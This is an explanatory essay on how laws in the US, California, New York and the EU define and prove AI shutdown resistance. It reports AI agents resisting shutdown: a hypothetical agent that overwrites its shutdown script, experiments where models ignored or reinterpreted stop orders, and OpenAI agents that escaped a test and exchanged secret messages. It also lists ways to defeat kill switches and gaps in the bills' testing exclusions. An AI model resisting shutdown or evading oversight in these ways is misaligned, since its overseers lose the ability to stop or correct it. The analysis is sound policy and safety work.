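# How a Ban on Shutdown-Resistant AI Could Become a Legal Test

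## What a ban on shutdown-resistant AI would forbid

An AI system resists shutdown when it prevents, delays or undermines its own shutdown after someone has ordered or announced it. A ban would make a company responsible for such conduct by its software. To apply the ban, a regulator or a court would need an exact definition of the conduct, a way to observe it, and a rule on who must prove what.

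US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. The sponsors complained in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that nothing obliged developers to keep a working way to intervene. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the shutdown powers passed before the next Congress sits in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

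Suppose a company sets an AI agent to work through 400 old invoices. After the 260th, the agent reads a notice that fetching the next file will shut down the machine. It replaces the contents of the shutdown script with a line that does nothing, then fetches the next file and finishes the job. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes similar scenes that researchers have staged with maths problems instead of invoices.

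A court could not call this a violation on these facts alone. It would want to know who wrote the notice, whether that person had authority over the agent, and whether the notice ordered anything or only gave a warning. It would also want to know whether the company had told the agent to finish all 400 invoices whatever happened, whether the agent had any sign that the file it overwrote was the shutdown script, and whether a technician could have switched the machine off all along.

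### The parts of the system

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often produced by automatic learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A language model takes in text and puts out text, and by itself it cannot open or change a file. It becomes an agent when a developer adds software that carries out its output as commands, feeds the results back to it, and repeats the cycle, so that it can act for many steps without a person approving each one. "AI system" means the model together with everything around it. The difference matters in court because the added software can also defeat a shutdown, for example by restarting any process that stops, without the model doing anything.

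The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the operator, here the company running the agent, places before everything else the model reads. A court would check it for an instruction to allow shutdown, or for a conflicting instruction to finish the job.

A sandbox is a controlled environment that restricts what untrusted software may do. NIST's *Sandbox* entry, in the US standards institute's glossary, notes that such software usually has no access to the file system or the network. Testers put agents in sandboxes so that failures do no harm. An agent that disables a shutdown script in a sandbox has usually not kept itself running in any meaningful way, since the tester can delete the whole environment from outside, but it has still shown how it responds to the shutdown notice.

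A log records what the model read, which commands it issued, what came back, and when. In the invoice case, a good log would show to the second when the agent overwrote the script, and whether it had read the script first. The log's reliability depends on who could write to it. An agent with permission to edit the shutdown script may well have had permission to edit the log.

### Two duties in one phrase

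A shutdown instruction is a command to stop an AI system or a process it runs, given by someone with authority over the system. A shutdown mechanism is whatever carries out that instruction, such as a script, a control panel, or a procedure for cutting the power.

People use "kill switch" for two separate duties, and either can be met without the other. The first is that the operator must be able to stop the system. This technical ability is called shutdown capability, and it does not depend on the system's cooperation. The second is that the system must not work against being stopped. Semafor touched on both when it reported that the House bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their models down, but that clever models may take steps to resist.

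In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not check users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The company used its shutdown capability, and the models' cooperation was never at issue. An operator can also keep that capability when an agent resists. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs to act, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." This is a vendor's description of its own product, but if it is right, an operator could always be able to shut down an agent that resisted every attempt to stop it.

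Conversely, the developer of an open-weight model can be unable to shut it down even though the model doesn't resist. Anyone can download the parameters and run a copy. The developer then has no means of stopping the copies on other people's machines, even if every copy halts promptly when its own operator tells it to.

Both duties are breached when an agent defeats its operator's only means of stopping it, which is the case that worries people most. Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* lists some ways an agent could do this: disabling the off switch, making promises or threats, copying itself to new servers, and blocking access to its power source.

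Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, puts much the same split into a formula. His subject is wider than shutdown and takes in any action beyond the limits an operator has set. At each step, the chance that such an action takes effect is

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent attempts the action and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. An agent that tries at one step in ten, behind a barrier that fails one time in a hundred, gets through at one step in a thousand. So does an agent that tries at one step in a hundred behind a barrier that fails one time in ten. A regulator who counts only successes cannot tell these agents apart, though the first makes ten times as many attempts. Bouke warns against reading a as a fixed trait of the agent, because what an agent attempts depends partly on the openings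 it finds and on whether earlier attempts met a block. With that caution, the formula tells a drafter something useful: a rule about resistance is a rule about a, and blocked attempts have to count.

A legislature has reason to address resistance as well as shutdown capability, because a drill with a cooperative system gives little information about a system that is working against the shutdown mechanism. The drill becomes less informative as systems become more able. Capability is still much easier to check, since an inspector can order a stop and time it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) thought it unwise to rely on restraining a system, since one smarter than its makers might find a way around limits that had looked solid to them. They wanted systems with no incentive to resist.

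### Why theorists expect resistance

The argument that such incentives arise by default goes back to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). The conference version, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing robot that nobody has programmed to value its own survival. The robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so any action that allows this scores very low by the only measure it has. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal that takes time to achieve.

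Soares and colleagues treated this as a design problem. They called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives to resist, and they asked whether a designer could make an agent corrigible by rewarding it for shutting down. The agent would pursue its normal goal unless somebody pressed the shutdown button, in which case it would receive a fixed reward c for shutting down. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, c is 2, and the chance of a press is one half. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Now suppose tampering with the button reduces the value of the task by 1 but cuts the chance of a press to one tenth. The agent will tamper, because doing so is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3.

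With these numbers, the agent gains nothing by tampering once c passes 7.75. But if c is well above 10, the agent does better shut down than at work, so it has a reason to get the button pressed, possibly by misbehaving on purpose. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general form. In their simple model, setting c equal to the value of carrying on makes the agent indifferent to the button, which removes both incentives. They knew of no design that met all their conditions, which included passing the obedience on to any agents the system builds.

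*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reaches a more hopeful result by making the agent unsure of its goal. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human allows the action only when it is good, waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

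Without uncertainty about what the human wants, the robot gains nothing by deferring. A robot certain that its action is worth +10 learns nothing by waiting, and it loses whenever the human presses the switch by mistake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon confirmed in a later model (*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, 2025) that this uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone. But it is not sufficient. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that the incentive to obey can vanish if the programmers have made a mistake in the reward function, which is when they would need the switch.

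Lawmakers should give these arguments less weight than the confident versions suggest. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires and, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports, concluded that one should give no better than even odds that such an agent will choose what promotes its own survival. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once. Staying on may serve one of them but still be the worse choice overall if the agent also values respecting people's wishes. He adds that a request changes the situation. His dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. An argument about what an agent prefers before a request therefore does not settle what it will do when asked to stop.

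*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation in systems up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limits. The paper states explicitly that this rating does not mean the risk is small.

So the theory is a good reason to test for resistance, but it doesn't prove that a given system resisted. It also affects how a court should understand the invoice case. On Omohundro's account, the agent could resist without fearing death or having a hidden plan, just because the script would have kept it from reaching invoice 400.

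### Four questions for any legal test

Overwriting the shutdown script is about as clear a case of resistance as there is. It is less clear whether an agent resists shutdown if it asks the operator to reconsider, finishes the current invoice before stopping, or notices that the script is broken and doesn't mention it. Soares and colleagues would fault the silence, because a corrigible system on their definition repairs safety measures or at least reports that they are broken. Thorstad's narrower version of the shutdown problem requires only that the system shut down on request and not try to prevent the request, in circumstances the designer has specified. A statutory phrase such as "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote from a Senate bill, could fit either reading.

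The rule may also require a particular state of mind. Under Bouke's definition, an action aimed at something outside the permitted set is an attempt regardless of motive. A legislature could copy that definition, require that the agent acted in order to stay on, or consider what people intended instead. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes the House bill's trigger as a risky action that the developer did not intend, so the relevant intent is the developer's.

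The evidence needed to prove a violation depends on what the ban forbids. If it forbids a single act of resistance, one trustworthy log may be enough. If it forbids a tendency to resist, testers have to run the agent many times under stated conditions and record blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Testers seldom keep such records. Bouke reviewed 102 published safety evaluations of agents and found none that reported everything his model requires.

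The last question is who must prove the case, and how convincingly. The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact remains in doubt. The company has the log, the system prompt and the model, and the regulator starts with none of them, so if the log for that afternoon is missing, the burden may decide the case. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. Suppose the log survives, and a judge thinks it 70 per cent likely that the agent was trying to keep itself running and 30 per cent likely that it was removing what looked like a faulty script. If the rule requires proof of that first purpose and puts the burden on the regulator, the regulator wins under "more likely than not" and loses under "beyond reasonable doubt".

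## How bills and laws define shutdown resistance

The legal effect of the invoice agent's conduct depends on which text a court applies. The conduct could make the system illegal, allow a government to order it shut down, require a company to file a report, or count as one more result in a government test. Drafters have used much the same phrases for all four purposes, although a loose definition does far more harm when it determines who goes to prison than when it only determines what testers record.

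### Resistance as a forbidden property

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, about three weeks before they introduced it. Two documents from the announcement treat shutdown resistance differently. A press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those that nobody may develop or deploy. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead assigns a new federal agency to supervise the removal of such capabilities.

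Suppose a company's own testers discover that its new model can disable a shutdown script. Under the press release, the company has already broken the law by developing the model. Under the summary, it must repair the model under an agency's supervision. The press release version needs a precise definition of the ability, because developing a model that has it would be a crime. An agency supervising repairs could work with a rougher definition.

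Both documents also describe a capability, whether or not a system ever uses it. An agent that could overwrite its shutdown script has this capability even if it stops whenever someone tells it to. On a broad reading, almost any agent with permission to edit the relevant file has it too.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, now S. 5493, on September 23. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the text, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them, and it counts use inside the company as deployment.

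According to Reason, two of the six are the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more, which are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Subverting a shutdown command is not among these five. Unless the sixth covers it, a prosecutor would have to fit the invoice agent under one of the others.

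The deception trait would cover the agent only if it hid what it did. The self-modification trait would cover it if "system" means the model together with everything around it, because the shutdown script would then be part of the system, and the agent modified its own functions by rewriting the script. If "system" means the model alone, the agent changed a file outside the system. The general phrase "could lead to" is also a weak basis for covering the agent, because overwriting a script doesn't make an agent more intelligent.

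The ban on superintelligence would not fill the gap. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition considers how the system responds to an order to stop. The ban would therefore cover a system that outperforms humans in most domains even if it always halts on request, but not an accounting agent that resists its shutdown script.

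The mental-state requirement in S. 5493 applies to people, not to AI systems. A commentary in Reason objects that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Roughly, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. The commentary also points out that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research, so the bill would outlaw products already on sale. A ban on the ability to subvert shutdown would face the same objection, since existing models have disabled shutdown scripts in experiments.

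Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that the sponsors were still promoting the bill on December 1. But Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) and so leave out shutdown.

Britain has a similar bill, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, covers both countries' efforts. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes its aim as preventing the development of "artificial superintelligence systems" in the UK and beyond. It therefore targets a class of system, as the American bill does. It is a private member's bill, and Out-Law notes that these very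 rarely become law.

### Resistance as a trigger for a government order

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the only one of these texts in which interference with a shutdown instruction, by itself, gives a government a power to act. The power belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, and it arises when a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

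- "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the technology;
- conduct of the technology that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the technology, from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, of something it can do, intends or has done;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", which has a definition of its own.

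None of these counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Rozen's description of the trigger as a risky action the developer did not intend fits the second and fourth kinds. The first kind requires neither harm nor any particular intention by the developer. It comes closest to the ordinary idea of shutdown resistance, but it leaves several questions unresolved.

The first clause names no actor. The second refers to conduct "of such technology" and the third to concealment "by such technology", so the drafters knew how to limit an incident to what an AI system does. American courts usually presume that such an omission is deliberate. On that reading, an employee who cuts the cable to the control panel, a hacker who blocks the order or a manager who countermands it has caused a covered incident. But a court could also conclude that Congress meant the first clause to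 concern the system's own behaviour, because the surrounding clauses all do.

The broad reading makes sense for an emergency power. If a dangerous system is still running an hour after someone ordered it shut down, the government has the same reason to step in whether the software or a saboteur kept it running. Copying the clause into a ban on shutdown-resistant AI would be a problem, because a system could then become unlawful through something a person did to it.

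Read literally, the clause also covers interference with the instruction but not with the shutdown itself. It would apply to an agent that intercepts the shutdown message, but not to one that receives the message and then disables the script so that no one can carry out the instruction. A court would probably treat both as interference, but slightly longer wording would have made this clear.

It is unclear whether the clause requires a mental element, such as intent. People normally use "sabotage" for deliberate acts, but "interfere" can also describe unintended effects, as when a fallen tree interferes with a signal. If the software around a model automatically restarts any stopped process, it could therefore "interfere" with a shutdown even though nothing in the system aimed at that result.

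The clause doesn't mention attempts either. Suppose the invoice agent tries to overwrite the script but lacks permission, and the shutdown goes ahead on time. That is hard to call interference with the instruction, so under this clause the government would have no trigger and the company would have no duty to report. If a company has good barriers, its agent could therefore try to resist shutdown every day without ever causing an incident of the first kind.

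### The goal that nobody intended

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario looks like a fallback for these cases. It covers a technology that pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", and gives examples after the word "including". The examples are subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, disobeying instructions in a high-stakes context such as critical infrastructure, changing operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization, and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

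It is unclear how the examples relate to the opening words. The invoice agent's goal was to process 400 invoices, as its operator intended. If the examples count only when the system is pursuing an unintended goal, the agent subverted a shutdown mechanism without causing a loss-of-control scenario. That would be a large gap, because Omohundro's argument implies that systems will resist shutdown to complete their assigned tasks.

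A regulator would reply that the agent acquired a second goal along the way, to stop the script from working, and that nobody intended that goal. This is a fair reading, and it gives the example about shutdown mechanisms a purpose. But if every step towards a goal is itself a goal, then an agent that opens the wrong folder while looking for an invoice has also pursued a goal that nobody intended, and the definition has no limit.

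The invoice case shows how much depends on this. If the notice that the agent read was only a warning, there was no instruction to interfere with, and the first kind of incident does not apply. Nobody died or lost $100 million. The agent concealed nothing, unless it also tampered with the log or the altered script counts as a disguise. That leaves the loss-of-control scenario. The narrow reading excludes that too, because the agent was doing the job it had been given, so one of the plainest possible cases of resistance is not a covered incident.

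The answer would be different if the operator had typed an order to stop before the agent gutted the script. The first clause would then apply whatever the agent's goal was. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore covers defiance of an order much better than it covers an agent that acts before an order is given.

An agency could not easily fix the wording later. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule every year, but it gives no such power over "covered incident". The Secretary could change which companies and systems the law covers, but Congress or the courts would have to decide what counts as interference.

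Those two adjustable definitions start out narrow. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. A covered entity offers such a technology to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company with the invoices almost certainly doesn't qualify. The duties would fall on the model's provider, which may never learn what happened on a customer's machine. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own use may not be covered either, because the definition includes only companies that make the technology available to a third party.

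### What counts as a test

A good reason to exclude testing is that the easiest way for a laboratory to comply would otherwise be to stop looking for shutdown resistance. Red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a laboratory doing this properly might see a model disable a shutdown script dozens of times in a week. If each occasion were a covered incident, the laboratory would have to report it to the government, and any of them could lead to an order to switch the model off.

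The AI Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming fairly tightly, as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to find flaws. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A company could therefore describe a trial release to ten thousand customers as a structured test, though a court might well reject that description.

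The OpenAI test that went wrong just before the bill shows the problem. In July more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found their own way to the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Once the agents reached another company's systems, the environment was no longer controlled, so what they did there was not red-teaming as the bill defines it. OpenAI could argue that it was still "other structured testing" because the agents were still working on the test it had set them. A government lawyer would answer that no structured test is designed around breaking into an outside company's computers.

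The government has the stronger argument, but Congress could have avoided the dispute by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the exclusion, so a company that won this argument would win it for both definitions.

Test results still matter despite the exclusion. In writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. Test results showing that a model disables its shutdown script in half of all trials are surely such evidence. But they can't justify an emergency order, which requires that an incident has already occurred.

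A provider must report shutdown resistance within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The resistance is not itself a violation. A company breaks the law if it lacks the ability to stop its system, fails to report the resistance, or disobeys an order. A provider whose model sabotages a shutdown instruction has therefore complied if it reports the sabotage and shuts the model down by other means the same day. The design relies heavily on shutdown capability because, once a system has defeated its off switch, a shutdown order is useful only if the company has another way to stop it.

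### Resistance as a test result

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a different approach a year earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The program would gather data on how likely each system is to produce an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior".

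This loss-of-control definition has seven limbs, and any one of them is enough. An AI system is in such a scenario if it

- (A) "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming";
- (B) departs from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- (C) changes operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- (D) operates beyond its intended scope;
- (E) pursues goals other than the intended ones;
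- (F) "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms"; or
- (G) otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Limb F applies on its own, so the question that complicates the House bill doesn't arise. The invoice agent subverted a shutdown mechanism, and it doesn't matter that it did so to finish its assigned work or that it had seen only a notice, not an order.

Limb A, though, covers almost everything that goes wrong with software. If a chatbot told to answer in 200 words writes 230, or an agent told to enter amounts in euros enters one in dollars, it has behaved contrary to its instruction, which is a loss-of-control scenario on the literal text. A court might narrow the definition through limb G, where "otherwise" suggests that the earlier limbs are also examples of unpredictable and harmful behaviour. The chatbot's 30 extra words would then not count. But that reading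 would also narrow limb F, and the invoice agent would no longer qualify unless disabling the script was harmful to humanity.

The breadth of the definition matters less here than it would in a criminal law, but it could still make the data misleading. Suppose testers run two agents through 1,000 trials each. The first makes an ordinary mistake in 120 trials and disables a shutdown script in 3 others, for a loss-of-control rate of 12.3 per cent. The second makes ordinary mistakes in 40 trials and disables the script in 30 others, for a rate of 7 per cent. The second looks safer, although it disables the script ten times as often. Testers would have to report limb F separately to measure shutdown resistance.

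"Scheming behavior" is narrower. It means behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", including by hiding true capabilities and objectives or by "attempting to subvert oversight mechanisms or shutdown mechanisms". An agent that writes in its log "I am disabling this script so that I can finish" has subverted a shutdown mechanism under limb F, but it has probably not schemed, because it has deceived nobody. A looser reading of "including" would treat every attempt to subvert a shutdown mechanism as deceptive, however open it was. The House bill has the same ambiguity, because it also states a general requirement and then gives an example that can occur without it.

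The definition of scheming includes an attempt to subvert, and the definition of an adverse AI incident includes an attempt to carry out any of the other kinds of incident. If the file system blocked the invoice agent from editing the script, the testers would record an incident, but the House bill's first clause probably would not cover the attempt.

The Risk Evaluation Act also differs from the House bill in that it does not exclude tests, because its purpose is to see what systems do in them. It would require developers to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and it would forbid deployment by any developer that refuses. The test results, however, would have almost no direct consequence for the developer. The act sets no passing standard, so a developer could lawfully release a system that had disabled its shutdown script in every trial. The findings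 would go into a formal report for the developer and a plan for permanent federal oversight, which the Secretary of Energy would have to submit to Congress within 360 days of enactment.

LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day Hawley introduced it. Like the other two federal bills, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

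### Resistance as a reportable incident

California has moved ahead of Congress with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. The act requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. Two of the four kinds of incident are close to shutdown resistance. One is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The statute doesn't define "loss of control", but the definition would seldom decide a case because the incident must also involve death or injury.

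The other kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk broadly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The invoice agent does not meet this definition if it acted openly. Even if it was deceptive, it probably does not qualify, because the script belonged to a customer. Under either heading, a developer has no duty to report an agent that openly refuses to shut down and hurts nobody.

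California's SB 53 handles testing better than the House bill does. It excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so the exclusion depends on the evaluation's purpose. If testers build a scenario to see whether a model will deceive them, and it does, the developer has nothing to report. The exclusion doesn't apply if they are testing the model's skill at mathematics and it secretly disables their monitoring, or if it breaks out of a cybersecurity test, provided the other conditions are met in that case. The House bill's phrase "other structured testing" could cover all three cases.

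SB 53 also covers resistance in a second way. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. This requirement covers the internal systems that the House bill may miss, but it only requires developers to have a plan and follow it. An act of resistance would be evidence about how good the plan was.

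New York's legislature first passed a broader definition than California's. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The quoted phrase would cover a model rewriting a shutdown script, even without proof of deception. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The agreed version largely follows California's definitions, so it will not produce many more incident reports than California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, and takes effect in January 2027.

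### Resistance as a fault in the design

European law doesn't define shutdown resistance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems are those used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and the list doesn't include ordinary invoice processing.

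Article 14 is mainly a rule about shutdown capability, but resistance can put a provider in breach of it. If a recruitment system disables its own stop button, the design falls short because no one can use the button to interrupt the system. A regulator wouldn't have to show what the system was pursuing, whether it deceived anyone, or whether the fault lay in the model or the surrounding software. Because the test is only whether the stop procedure works, Article 14 avoids nearly all the problems of definition in the American texts. However, it barely covers a system that tries to resist and fails, since the button still works.

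The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses shutdown more directly. Developers of the most capable models can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Signatories must assess four specified risks, including loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They must evaluate their models for this risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Disabling a shutdown script in a laboratory test therefore counts against a model even before its release, unlike under the House bill. But each developer sets how much risk it will accept, subject to review by the EU's AI Office, so the code doesn't fix how much resistance is too much.

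The Act requires reports of incidents in use only when they lead to serious harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. As in California, an agent that defies an order but harms nobody would usually go unreported.

### The texts compared

The table is current as of December 2026. "Mental element" covers any requirement about what a person or system intended, knew or was aiming at.

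| Text | Conduct | Mental element | Treatment of tests | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Displaying any of six "precursor" traits; the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a ban on systems able to subvert shutdown commands | Recklessness by a person is enough for criminal penalties, according to Reason | The ban covers development and possession, so it reaches systems still in the laboratory | The system is illegal; up to 20 years in prison, as Stan reports | Introduced September 2026 |
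| AI Kill Switch Act | Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful shutdown instruction; concealment; loss of control | None stated for interference; loss of control requires a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | Excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing" | Report within 15 days; possible government order | Introduced July 2026 |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, or any of six other limbs; scheming; attempts | None for subversion; scheming requires behaviour "to deceive" | Tests are the main source of evidence | Goes into test reports and advice to Congress; no pass mark | In committee since September 2025 |
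| California SB 53 | Loss of control that injures someone; deceptive subversion of the developer's controls | Deception, for the second kind | Excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it | Report within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Report within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
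| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system that people cannot effectively oversee or stop | None | Providers must show compliance before sale | Breach of a design duty | Adopted 2024; original start date August 2026, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone |
| EU code of practice | Risk that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None | Developers must test, and the results count | Developer must reduce the risk to a level it has justified | Voluntary; published July 2025 |

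## Which instructions and which conduct should count

Drafters could avoid many of these disputes by basing the definition on things that leave a record. Under one version, an AI system would resist shutdown if it kept working past the time allowed for stopping after a valid shutdown instruction had reached it, or if it interfered with the shutdown after receiving either that instruction or notice that a shutdown was coming. Interference would mean acting in a way that would make the shutdown fail, come late or miss part of the system, even if the attempt was blocked.

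The invoice agent meets this definition because it overwrote the script after reading the notice. If it had only fetched the next file, it would not have met the definition, because nobody had told it to stop and the fetch would have triggered the shutdown anyway.

### What makes an instruction valid

An instruction is valid if someone gave it, it reached the system, its meaning was clear, the giver had authority, and no higher-ranking instruction contradicted it. Suppose the company with the invoices orders its agent to stop and allows it 30 seconds. A good log might contain these entries:

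| Time | Entry | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The control panel sends "Stop all work and end this session within 30 seconds", signed with the duty manager's digital key | Someone gave the instruction, in these words |
| 14:02:11 | The same text appears in the model's input | The instruction reached the model |
| 14:02:15 | A signature check returns "verified" | It came from the holder of the manager's key |
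| 14:02:48 | The agent requests invoice 261 | It began new work 37 seconds after the order reached it |

The first entry should come from the control panel's log, on a machine that the agent can't write to. That entry proves only that the manager sent the message. An agent waiting for a slow website may not read a message until ten minutes after it arrives, so the second entry has to come from a record of what the model read.

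A shutdown order can also reach one part of a system and not another. If the operator sends it to the software around the model, the model may never receive it. If that software then fails to quit, the system keeps running through no fault of the model. The log should therefore record which part received the order.

A clear instruction specifies what must stop and by when. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* explains that the House bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. An agent that continues slowly after an order to throttle has obeyed that order.

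The wording of a shutdown message also matters in practice. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of software agents at work partway through, inserted one of six shutdown messages, and observed what seven models did next in 63,000 trials. One message mentioned only that the team requesting the work had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. Models seldom continued after reading it, but a court could hardly call continuing defiance, because nobody had ordered them to stop.

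Another message warned the agent that it had used 95 per cent of its text budget and ordered it to terminate immediately. The model, Kimi K3, replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." The order was explicit, but the model treated it as a deadline. A legal test should therefore depend on whether a competent reader would have understood the instruction. Otherwise, a system could escape the rule by misreading plain words. Agreeing on standard wording before the system goes into use would settle most disputes about whether an instruction was clear.

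Deciding who has the authority to order a shutdown is harder, because several companies may each control part of one system. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe shutdown controls at levels from the chip to the network, each with an "intervention owner" who may not be the developer. A court would need a register, drawn up in advance, listing who may stop each part. California oil refineries already divide this power. According to the law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

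The system also needs a way to check who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Biyani and colleagues dealt with this by signing their shutdown messages and letting the models ask for a signature check. On one set of command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 per cent of trials in earlier runs without signatures, but it always stopped in the runs with them.

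The researchers also hid unauthorised stop messages in files that the agents had to read, again without signatures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 unauthorised messages. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none, but it also ignored nearly half of the authorised ones on the same set of tasks. When stop messages are unsigned, a regulator can't easily tell whether a system that ignores them is defiant or cautious.

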